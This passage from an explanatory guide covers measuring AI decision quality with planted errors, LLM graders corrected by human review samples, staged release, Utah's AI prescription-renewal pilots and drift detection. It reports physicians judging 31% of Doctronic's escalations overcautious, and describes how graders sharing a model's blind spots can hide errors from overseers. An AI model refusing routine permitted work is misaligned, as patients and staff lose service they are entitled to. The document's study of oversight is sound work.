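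The insurer can measure how much the examiners miss by planting errors. It mixes in claims whose right answers it has already established, some with deliberately wrong decisions attached, and counts how many the examiners get right. In a blind review, the examiner sees only the claim, and the insurer then compares the examiner's decision with the planted one. If examiners caught 75 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from 65% to 83%. Specificity costs more to estimate precisely. If examiners passed 490 of 500 decisions known to be right, their specificity could be from 96.4% to 99%, and over that range the formula would turn a reported 4.9% into a true rate of about 2% to 5%. These 600 reviews would cost $9,000, twice as much as the original sample, not counting the work of preparing the claims. Planted errors can also mislead if they are easier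 to spot than the model's real ones, or so common that the examiners look harder than usual.

A minimum time per review would have prevented denials in 1.2 seconds. If an examiner costs $60 an hour, $15 buys 15 minutes, so a ten-minute minimum would add nothing to the invented insurer's budget. But a minimum doesn't ensure that anyone reads the file, since an examiner can leave it open and do something else. Review times are more useful as a warning. If the fastest examiners also miss the most planted errors, the insurer knows which examiners' reviews to have redone.

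Finally, the examiners should not depend on anyone who gains if the model passes. That rules out the vendor's employees and any examiners whose manager has promised the board the $1.6 million saving. Hiring outsiders at, say, $25 a review would add $3,000 to the cost of a 300-claim sample, and outsiders might know the policy less well. The insurer could instead use its own senior examiners, have them report to someone with no stake in the result, and pay outsiders to repeat 50 of the reviews for $1,250.

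## Using automated graders to need fewer human reviews

Careful human review is expensive, so many companies have a second model judge the first one's decisions. This automated grader reads the claim, the policy and the decision, and marks the decision right or wrong. If grading costs the invented insurer 5 cents a claim, $1,000 would pay for grading 20,000 claims but only about 67 reviews by senior examiners.

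### Why a grader is not enough by itself

If the grader marks 6% of 20,000 decisions as wrong, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points. But that margin doesn't account for the grader's own mistakes. If the examiners would mark 4% as wrong, a strict grader could mark 6% and a lax one 2%. Grading another 100,000 claims wouldn't show whether the insurer's grader was strict or lax.

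Some graders err mostly in one direction. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three models judge whether evidence supported statements from AI search systems. In a sample of 102 statements, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the human annotator had accepted, probably because it applied a stricter standard to borderline cases.

Mistakes that the grader shares with the model are more dangerous, because they make the model look better than it is. If the model misapplies the rule on missed connections, a grader that makes the same mistake will pass all 4,000 resulting wrong decisions a year. Adding a second grader may not help. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses two automated procedures to judge models' responses and treats agreement between them as corroboration, not independent human validation.

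Companies often compare a grader with people on a small sample, then rely on the grader alone if the two agree often enough. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human ratings once the grader is approved. Good average agreement can also hide areas of poor agreement. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between models and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on what they were rating. Kim would instead keep the human ratings as the measure of quality and use the grader to reduce how many are needed.

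### The combined estimate

Prediction-powered inference does this by grading every case, having people review a random sample, and using the sample to correct the grader:

estimated error rate = grader's rate on all claims + (examiners' rate − grader's rate, both on the reviewed claims)

Suppose the grader marks 6% of the insurer's 20,000 claims as wrong. Examiners review a random 400 and find 4% wrong, while the grader marks 5.5% of the same 400 as wrong. The grader overstated the sample's error rate by 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate for all 20,000 claims is 6% + (4% − 5.5%) = 4.5%. This is higher than the examiners' 4% because the grader marked a smaller share of claims as wrong in the sample than in the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than average.

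The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, because the random sample measures the grader's bias. It estimates the error rate the examiners would report if they reviewed all 20,000 claims, so it reflects their mistakes, which can be considerable. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts agreed with each other on one difficult label with a kappa of 0.54, about the same as a grader's agreement with an expert (0.52).

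The estimate's precision depends on whether the grader and the examiners object to the same claims. Suppose their verdicts on the 400 claims were as follows.

| | Grader: wrong | Grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners: wrong | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Examiners: right | 10 | 374 | 384 |
| Total | 22 | 378 | 400 |

The grader and the examiners agree on 96.5% of claims. Yet the combined estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 points, hardly better than the ±1.9 from the examiners' reviews alone. The formula counts all of the grader's flags as errors, although the examiners confirmed only 12 of the 22.

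The remedy is to give the grader less weight. The examiners found errors in 54.5% of the flagged decisions and 1.1% of the others. A flag therefore raises the chance of an error by about 53 points, and the best weight for the grader is 0.53:

estimated error rate = 4% + 0.53 × (6% − 5.5%) = 4.3%

The margin of error falls to ±1.5 points, which the examiners alone would need about 645 reviews to match.

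*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) shows that the weight matters with real data too. Wang and Li used three language models to label news sentences, online comments and protest reports, then corrected the results with a limited number of human labels. On the comments and protest reports, giving full weight to the models' chosen categories produced larger errors than using the human labels alone. When they instead used the human labels to learn how to adjust the models' answers, the results were better than with human labels alone for every model and dataset.

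Wang and Li also recommend keeping the probabilities that a model assigns to each category, not only its top choice. With the learned adjustment, this reduced errors by another 0.6% to 4.1%. On the news sentences and protest reports, the improvement was equivalent to roughly 6% to 12% of the human labels at the smaller budgets they highlight. They were estimating relationships between variables, so the savings for a simple error rate may differ.

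### How many reviews a grader saves

When the insurer has graded many claims, the grader's overall average contains almost no sampling error. The remaining error comes from differences between the examiners' verdicts and the weighted grader's verdicts on the reviewed claims. At the best weight, the grader accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the examiners' verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between the two. Only the rest of the variation has to be averaged out by human review, so

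reviews needed = reviews needed without a grader × (1 − ρ²).

The table applies this to the 780 reviews in the insurer's earlier acceptance plan.

| Correlation | Saving in reviews | Reviews with the precision of 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 710 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 585 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 281 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 148 |

In the example with 400 reviews, the correlation is 0.62 and the saving is about 39%, despite 96.5% agreement.

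Kim gives a version of the formula for a limited number of graded cases. With a squared correlation of 0.70 and 2,000 graded cases, 65 human reviews can replace 200. Grading more cases could not bring the number below 60. If the grader is poor, grading more cases saves very few human reviews. With a squared correlation of 0.1, replacing 100 human reviews takes 95 reviews with 200 graded cases and 92 with 400.

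Correlations of 0.8 may be hard to reach. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared a grader with the average of three people's ratings on 198 chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, which would reduce the number of human reviews needed by about 31% and 18%. These figures are rough, because rank correlation isn't quite the quantity in the formula and a written insurance policy may leave less room for disagreement than a helpfulness scale.

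Kim also considers reviewing a larger share of the cases where the grader is less reliable. Suppose the squared correlation between grader and human judgments is 0.8 for half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 for the other half. With the best division of reviews between the halves, 94 reviews give the same precision as 200 without the grader, but reviewing the same share of each half would need only about 101. In Kim's comparisons, the saving from an unequal division reached 12.9% when the grader was excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, but was barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

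### When to buy a human review

Since grading also costs money, the insurer has to decide how many claims to grade as well as how many to review. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of graded cases that should get an expensive rating:

share = √[(cost of a grade / cost of a review) × M / (V − M)]

Here V is the variance of the human verdicts, and M is the average squared difference between the grader's score and the human verdict. If M is nearly as large as V, or larger, the grader isn't worth using and people should rate every case in the sample.

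For the invented insurer, an examiner's verdict counts as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so V is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If the insurer scores each flagged claim as 0.545 and each passed claim as 0.011, M is about 0.0235. With these values, the formula gives the share of graded claims to review as 7.3%, about one in 14. To match the precision of 780 reviews, the insurer would grade about 6,900 claims and review 500 of them, for about $7,840 instead of $11,700. Grading all 20,000 would save another 15 reviews, worth $225, but add $656 in grading costs.

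A second rule makes each case's chance of review proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that case, and always requires a human rating when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Weighting each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of review keeps the estimate unbiased. The insurer would review about 24% of flagged claims and 5% of passed ones, and the total cost would fall to about $5,240. These figures assume the insurer knows how often the grader is wrong about each kind of claim, but its estimate for passed claims is based on only four errors.

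According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the gain depends on three conditions besides the price of grading:

- The grader's overall error must be low.
- The human ratings must vary enough for the grader to have something to predict.
- For the second rule to beat a fixed share, the grader must be much less reliable on some cases than on others, and the user must be able to tell which.

Their best-known result comes from estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the second rule needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. On a subset of only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%. However, both raters were AI models, not people. The expensive one was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's ratings on other comparisons.

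The insurer's situation is closer to the paper's question-answering test, which used human labels and learned its settings from 200 fully labelled examples. Both rules still beat human labels alone, but choosing cases by uncertainty did little better than reviewing a fixed share, so the 60% saving is a poor forecast for claims review.

### Choosing cases and correcting the estimate

An automated grader can guide which cases people review and correct the result afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two gains separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three collections of human preferences between AI answers, and human judgments of whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with evidence. Because all the human labels already existed, the researchers could hide them, reveal only those a method selected, and compare the method's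 estimate with the result from all the labels.

The starting method is stratified sampling, which sorts cases into ten bins by the grader's score and has humans review the same share of each bin. When humans labeled a quarter of the cases, leaving out the bins raised the mean squared error on the preference data by between 7% and 62%. With the bins, the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%.

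The two uses overlap because they draw on the same scores. With the insurer's yes-or-no grader and two bins, they give the same estimate. The grader flags 6% of the 20,000 claims and passes 94%, so the bin method gives 54.5% × 6% + 1.1% × 94% = 4.3%, which matches the weighted correction.

Giving more reviews to bins that looked uncertain was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in its top bin as almost certainly good, but people accepted only 77% of them. The method had cut that bin's reviews from 25 to five. An insurer could make the same mistake by reviewing too few of the claims that its grader passes with high confidence.

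Liu and colleagues also tried using part of the budget for a pilot to learn where people's verdicts varied. Dividing the reviews based on both the pilot's findings and the grader's scores reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the scores alone. But the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An insurer that relied on such an interval might accept bad models more often than it intended.

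More accurate estimates didn't always lead to better decisions. With 250 labels per system, dividing reviews by apparent uncertainty improved most of the individual estimates but identified the best system only 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for equal shares. With 100 labels, it chose the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. Choosing the best system depends on how accurately the differences between systems are estimated, particularly between the leading ones. An insurer comparing several vendors' models should therefore test how often its method picks the right vendor. Equal shares within score bins seem the best starting point, since they don't require a pilot or trust in the grader's confidence.

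### Buying part of a judgment

People could also review every case in a sample but answer only some of the questions about each. An insurance examiner might decide whether the policy covers an event and leave the arithmetic to the automated grader. Tan, Sagan and colleagues studied this idea in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as novelty and the strength of the evidence, and tried to predict the paper's average score from a model's assessments of all ten and human assessments of a few.

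When combined with assessments from GPT models, human assessments of two or three aspects predicted the score about as well as human assessments of all ten did alone. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took four or five. The best rules for choosing aspects favoured those that influenced the score and whose human assessments were hard to predict from the model's. Choosing the aspects on which the model and the reviewers disagreed most worked less well, because some of them had little influence on the score.

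The reviewers in this study had already written complete reviews, and a language model extracted the aspect scores from them. The results therefore don't show that judging two aspects takes a fifth of the time. An examiner may have to read the whole file to answer even one question about a claim.

### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, even a little disagreement with human reviewers can make a grader useless. Under the rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a yes-or-no grader used at full weight saves this insurer no reviews if it disagrees with the examiners on more than about 3.8% of claims. The grader in the example disagrees on 3.5%.

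Adjusting the weight helps with ordinary errors but not with very rare ones. Suppose the same grader looks for critical errors, which occur in one claim in 1,000, and still catches 75% of them while wrongly flagging 2.6% of other claims. Its squared correlation with the examiners would fall from 0.39 to 0.02, so it would save only 2% of the reviews. *The RAT* (2026) reports a similar problem in evaluating systems that look up documents before answering. Its automated judge produced so many false positives that even a large number of its labels couldn't replace a modest amount of human labelling.

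The grader would still be useful for finding critical errors. Among 20,000 claims, it would flag about 535, including 15 of the 20 critical errors. Reviewing all the flagged claims would cost about $8,000, or $535 for each critical error found, compared with $15,000 by random review. The insurer would still have to sample the claims the grader passed to learn how many critical errors it missed.

### When the grader resembles the model

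A grader from the same model family may have learned from much of the same text, and so may misread the same policy wording. Suppose half of the insurer's wrong decisions come from such shared misreadings, and the grader passes all of them. Suppose also that it catches 75% of the other errors and wrongly flags 2.6% of correct decisions. It would then mark about 4% of claims wrong, which matches the true error rate only because its false alarms happened to offset the errors it missed. The insurer might conclude that the grader was excellent, although it had caught only 37.5% of the errors.

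The combined estimate would remain unbiased, because the examiners' random sample includes claims that both models got wrong. But the saving in reviews would drop from 39% to about 12%. Using the grader to choose which claims to review would be more dangerous, since it would direct examiners away from the mistakes both models share.

Using a grader from another developer should help, but models from two developers can still make the same systematic errors. If the errors that examiners find in a random sample of passed claims cluster around one rule, the grader and the model probably misapply that rule in the same way.

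### When the grader has already seen the answers

Engineers may improve a grader by adjusting its instructions until it agrees with the examiners. If they then use the same 400 reviews to correct its results, the correction fails. Suppose the adjusted grader matches the examiners on all 400 claims but still marks 6% of the other claims as wrongly decided. The measured difference between the grader and the examiners would be zero, so the insurer would report an error rate of about 6% instead of 4.5%, with almost no apparent sampling error.

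Wang and Li avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the cases into five groups and adjust the model's answers in each group using only the human labels from the other four. This works when software makes the adjustment, but if engineers have read all 400 reviews and rewritten the instructions by hand, the insurer needs new reviews for the correction.

Tuning can also make the insurer buy too few reviews. Kim warns that a pilot may overstate how well the grader predicts human ratings, and suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of the correlation. If the insurer expected a correlation of 0.8 and the true one was 0.5, it would buy 281 reviews expecting the precision of 780 reviews without the grader, but get the precision of only about 375.

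## Moving from full review to spot checks

Staged release means letting a model take over decisions in steps, with people reviewing less of its work at each step. At first, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. Then the model acts alone, and people review every decision afterwards. Finally, they review only a sample. The company writes down in advance what the model must achieve before each reduction in review.

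The middle step lets the company see the model act alone while still finding most errors within days. By then some of the harm is hard to undo. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a week late, but it may never recover a payment it shouldn't have made, and a patient may already have taken the wrong pill.

The hypothetical insurer could use the plan below. During the first two stages, it gives the model randomly chosen claims and leaves the rest to its staff. Examiners decide each claim before they see the model's answer.

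| Stage | Claims reviewed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 780 | Advance if at most 40 decisions are wrong and none is a critical error |
| Review after release | 1,000 | Advance if at most 52 are wrong and none is a critical error |
| Spot checks | 300 a month | Go back to reviewing everything if 23 or more are wrong in a month |

If the examiners were always right and found no critical errors, a model as good as the staff would pass both of the first two stages about 93% of the time, and a model that erred in 6.7% of claims would do so about 0.2% of the time. The reviews in these two stages would cost $26,700. The rule for going back matters because a company that has already moved its examiners to other work will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

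### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah is using staged release for AI systems that renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to stop enforcing particular rules against one company for up to 12 months at a time. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the office signed such an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The system checks the patient's identity and current prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

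Published accounts of the stages differ. The signed contract, which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets them out in part 3C of Schedule B:

1. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
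2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

Medical Economics (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describe physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule so that each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change. Medical Economics reported the per-class version in January 2026, so the company may have planned it before the contract required it.

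Dinsmore also describes a 10% sample directly after the first stage, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. But the contract requires physicians to review all 1,000 patients' cases in the second stage. The state lists no change to this requirement, so the full review presumably still applies.

Counting by group is an improvement because, under the old rule, a class of drugs that made up 2% of requests would have had only about five reviews before the system could renew those drugs on its own. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, the first stage now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions. But rare classes advance slowly. The same 2% class would reach 250 prescriptions only after about 12,500 requests of all kinds.

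The contract's larger weakness is that part 3C doesn't state how often physicians must agree with Doctronic's system for it to advance. Doctronic must only report the agreement rates, separately for renewals and denials. The contract also has no rule for returning to full review if later results are poor. Customers have some protection, because the office can refuse to let the system advance and can end the agreement at any time. But that protection depends on the office's judgment after it has seen the results, when a disappointing rate is easiest to excuse.

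### The first results

In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. A second physician examined the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate, as Fierce Healthcare reports.

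Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 95% with 250 cases, and from 78% to 98% with only 50.

Out of every 100 requests, physicians immediately agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommended renewals and judged about nine of the 28 escalations unnecessary. Overcaution was the most common reason for disagreement. An unnecessary escalation makes the patient wait and takes up a physician's time, which is a much smaller harm than renewing a drug that the patient should stop taking.

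The 97% figure is less informative than the 91%. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some renewals the first had approved.

Both figures also have two weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and were approving renewals the system had already recommended, so they were probably inclined to defer. And they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a patient's recent kidney trouble, the physician might see nothing wrong with the renewal.

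Doctronic had a more impressive figure before the pilot. Its proposal to the state, included in the contract, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study.

The two studies measured different things, so the fall from 99.2% to 91% doesn't mean that the system got worse. Someone with a sore throat needs a diagnosis and a treatment, while someone renewing a blood-pressure drug needs a check that the drug still suits them. The urgent-care study also compared the system's plan with a clinician's, whereas Utah's physicians could withhold agreement simply because they wanted a laboratory result. Finally, the 91% covers only the cases that the system recommended, while the 99.2% covers all 500 urgent-care cases.

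The earlier study may also have used a loose standard for a match. The leading diagnoses agreed in only 81% of visits, so in at least 18% the treatment plans matched even though the diagnoses did not. This could happen because many minor illnesses call for the same rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment weak evidence about drugs that people take for years. Evidence from urgent care could justify starting a supervised pilot, but not skipping any of its stages.

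### The licensing board's objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a chance to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

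The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals.

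The reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't settle whether the system should later work alone. The board's point about reassessment is particularly hard to test by reviewing renewals one at a time. A physician might approve each of four renewals as safe, yet would have switched the patient to a better drug after a proper consultation. To detect this, reviewers would have to follow a sample of patients for a year and compare their treatment with that of similar patients who saw a doctor. The required visits limit the problem, but the agreement rate can't show by how much.

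In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered the related criticism that Doctronic relied on a record of filled prescriptions without the patient's full medical record. The office acknowledged that full records matter most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. A strict requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Ordinary renewals also often happen without full records.

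That may be the right policy for access to medicine, but it leaves a gap in the validation. Reviewers could measure the effect of the missing records by obtaining them for a random sample of consenting patients and deciding those renewals again. If they changed their decisions in 5% of cases, the state would know that a 91% agreement rate based on the system's own file was too high.

In response to the objections, the state removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and set up a working group with the board. It also began an independent evaluation and third-party checks of the company's data, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board. The slides report that physicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is a useful comparison with human performance, but errors can differ in severity even when agreement rates are equal.

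Early evidence on severity was reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated each disagreement between its system and its physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

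Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first stage. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision from the state. HealthDay (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the program despite the board's protest.

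### Nolla Health's 95% threshold

Another Utah pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, has an explicit pass mark. Nolla Health's app scores the severity of acne from photographs of an adult's face and can prescribe a cream or gel, but not oral drugs, only if the acne is mild or moderate. Unlike Doctronic's system, it starts new treatments. The pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

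The pilot starts with 100 patients whose prescriptions a physician must check before they go to a pharmacy, HealthDay reports. The app then prescribes on its own to another 400 patients, and physicians review its work each week. After that, they review at least 10% of it each month. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients, but he may have meant the total for both stages. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's first results.

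To advance, the app's prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's account of the agreement. The app must also miss no "hard stops", which are patients it should send straight to a physician because they do not qualify for the drug. This is stricter than a rule against serious harm, because the app fails if it misses one such patient, even if that patient is not seriously harmed.

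The table shows how often apps of different quality would meet the 95% requirement, assuming one decision per patient and the same requirement in both stages.

| True agreement with physicians | Passes on the first 100 patients | Passes on the next 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 96% | 79% | 87% |
| 95% | 62% | 56% |
| 93% | 29% | 7% |
| 90% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Reviewing the first 100 patients' cases is enough to stop most apps that agree with physicians only 90% of the time. It is less reliable for distinguishing 93% agreement from 96%, and reviewing the next 400 helps a great deal with that. Nolla claims more than 96% agreement in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true figure is exactly 96%, the app has about a one in five chance of failing the first stage. The state should expect some good systems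 to fail and decide beforehand whether they can try again, since repeated attempts would also let bad systems through.

The hard-stop condition is a weak test at first because few patients should trigger a hard stop. Suppose Nolla's app should stop for 5% of patients but fails to stop for one in five of them. It would then miss a hard stop in 1% of patients, but would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without a miss. Its chance of getting through all 500 would be only 0.7%. Nolla also has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. These reports may reveal missed hard stops that the reviewers overlooked, but only if the misses cause noticeable harm.

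Utah has set a stricter standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before monthly random checks begin. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed this test.

However, a pass mark can be so high that even a flawless system would probably fail if reviewers judged honestly. Suppose two physicians, working independently, each make mistakes in just under 5% of renewals and so disagree about 9% of them. A flawless system would agree with either physician about 95% of the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of exceeding 98% agreement on 250 requests. It would be likely to pass only if the physicians deferred to it. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut, but the state should measure how often blind reviewers agree with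 one another before it sets the pass mark.

The state announced August AI's pilot together with Nolla's. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for adults whose conditions are stable. Its system compares each request with pharmacy records and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, Holland & Knight reports. Prescribers will first review each refill before it reaches the patient, and will review refills afterward only in later phases. Regulators must give written approval for any reduction in human oversight, according to HealthDay. This gives someone outside the company a chance to notice problems that the agreed measures miss, but it works best alongside a numerical threshold.

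### When a validation expires

Evidence from a staged release applies only to the model version, rules and customer group it covered. When any of these changes, the company has to ask which of its earlier reviews are still valid.

The most obvious change is an update to the model. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, calls one version of this problem "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Once an organisation has adopted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes without the scrutiny the original received.

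Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians often found it overcautious. If the system began recommending all the kinds of renewals that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily, its share of recommended renewals would rise from 72% to about 81%. Roughly one recommendation in nine would then be a kind it used to escalate. These are likely to be closer calls than the rest, and the 91% agreement rate included none of them. Part 3C doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after such a change.

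Repeating every stage after each small update would be expensive, and a company might put off useful corrections as a result. The invented insurer could spend less by running the new version on the 1,780 claims that already have reference decisions from the first two stages and seeing which decisions changed. If 50 did, examiners could review those again for $750. The insurer should then review a few hundred new claims, in case the vendor adjusted the model to suit the old ones.

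New groups of patients or new drugs can make a validation out of date even if the model stays the same. Nolla's acne pilot in Utah is open only to adults, but the company's medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. Success with adults would be poor evidence about teenagers. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some medicines for diabetes and weight loss later. Each such addition needs its own reviews.

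Sometimes only the mix of customers changes. Suppose the insurer's model is wrong on 12% of claims with foreign-language documents and 3% of others, as in the earlier example. If the foreign-language share grew from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate would rise from 3.9% to 5.7%. The insurer could calculate this without reviewing more claims if it had measured the two rates separately. It should still check that the new foreign-language claims resemble the old ones.

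A policy change affects only some decisions, and earlier reviews of the rest remain good evidence. In the same May memo that discussed medical records, Utah's office proposed removing flecainide and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of three blood-thinning drugs. Removing flecainide doesn't affect the evidence about other drugs. But the new questions change how the system handles the blood thinners, so earlier reviews of those renewals are no longer good evidence. Likewise, if the insurer rewrote its rule on missed connections, it would need to review a new sample of those claims but could still rely on its results for lost luggage.

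The insurer should also repeat part of the validation on a set date, perhaps a year ahead, even if it knows of no change, because customers change gradually and a vendor may update a model without announcing it.

### Using control limits to detect drift

Drift is a gradual or unannounced change in how well a model performs. Spot checks can reveal it, but the number of errors in a sample varies by chance, so the company needs a rule for judging whether a rise in errors means the model has become worse. Walter Shewhart developed control charts in the 1920s to make the same kind of judgment about factory production.

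A control chart plots each month's result against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If examiners review n decisions a month and the usual error rate is p, the common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

upper limit = np + 3 × √(np(1 − p))

For the insurer, with 300 reviews a month and a 4% error rate, this is 12 + 3 × 3.4, or about 22, so the insurer plans to return to full review at 23 errors. If the error rate stayed at 4%, there would be a false alarm in only about one month in 400. If it doubled to 8%, the chart would give an alarm in about 61% of months, so the insurer would wait less than two months on average. Smaller increases would take longer to detect. At 6.7%, the chance of an alarm would be only about 28% a month.

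The insurer should base p on the error rate that its examiners reported during validation, even if their mistakes make it differ from the true rate. If they usually reported 4.9%, as in the earlier example, an alarm set at 23 errors would go off falsely about once every three years. A change in the examiners, such as a stricter one joining the team, can also look like drift. Planting the same known claims each month helps distinguish the two. The insurer should also investigate very low counts, because a month with no errors among 300 claims is more likely to result from careless reviewing than from a model that has suddenly stopped making errors.

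The insurer can detect some signs of drift without human review. One is a change in the share of claims refused. The insurer decides about 16,700 claims a month, so if it normally refuses 10%, chance would rarely move the monthly figure outside 9.3% to 10.7%. It can also run the same 200 stored claims through the model every week and count how many answers change. This can reveal an unannounced update within days, provided the insurer knows how much the answers normally vary. Neither measure shows whether the new decisions are worse, but examiners can use both to decide when to check.

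### How little a small spot check can detect

A percentage of decisions can amount to very few reviews. If Nolla's app treats 200 patients a month, 10% is only 20 of them. Should 2% of its prescriptions be wrong, the chance of finding even one error in a month's sample is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

In two months out of three, the reviewers would find no errors. They would need 149 reviews, more than seven months' worth, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, one error in 20 reviews is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Utah could avoid this by requiring review of 10% of each month's cases or a fixed number such as 150, whichever is larger, and of every case in months with fewer cases than the fixed number.

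The invented insurer would have the same difficulty if it cut its spot checks to 20 a month. The formula for the upper limit would then set the alarm at four errors. If the model's error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, only 7% of months would have four or more errors, and the insurer would wait 14 months on average for an alarm. Lowering the alarm to three errors would reduce the wait to about five months but cause a false alarm roughly every two years.

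If the error rate doubled, the system would make about 670 more wrong decisions each month, costing the insurer and its customers $200,000. Reviewing 300 claims a month instead of 20 would cost another $4,200 a month and detect the change about three months sooner, even if the smaller sample used the lower alarm. The larger sample would therefore pay for itself if the error rate doubled just once in ten years.

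## When human review costs more than it is worth

A company has to decide separately whether to pay people to test the model before launch and whether to pay them to check every decision afterwards. The test costs about the same however many decisions the model will make, while the cost of checking everything grows with each decision. At high volume, the test may therefore be well worth its cost even though checking everything is not, while at low volume even the test may cost too much.

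### The all-or-none rule

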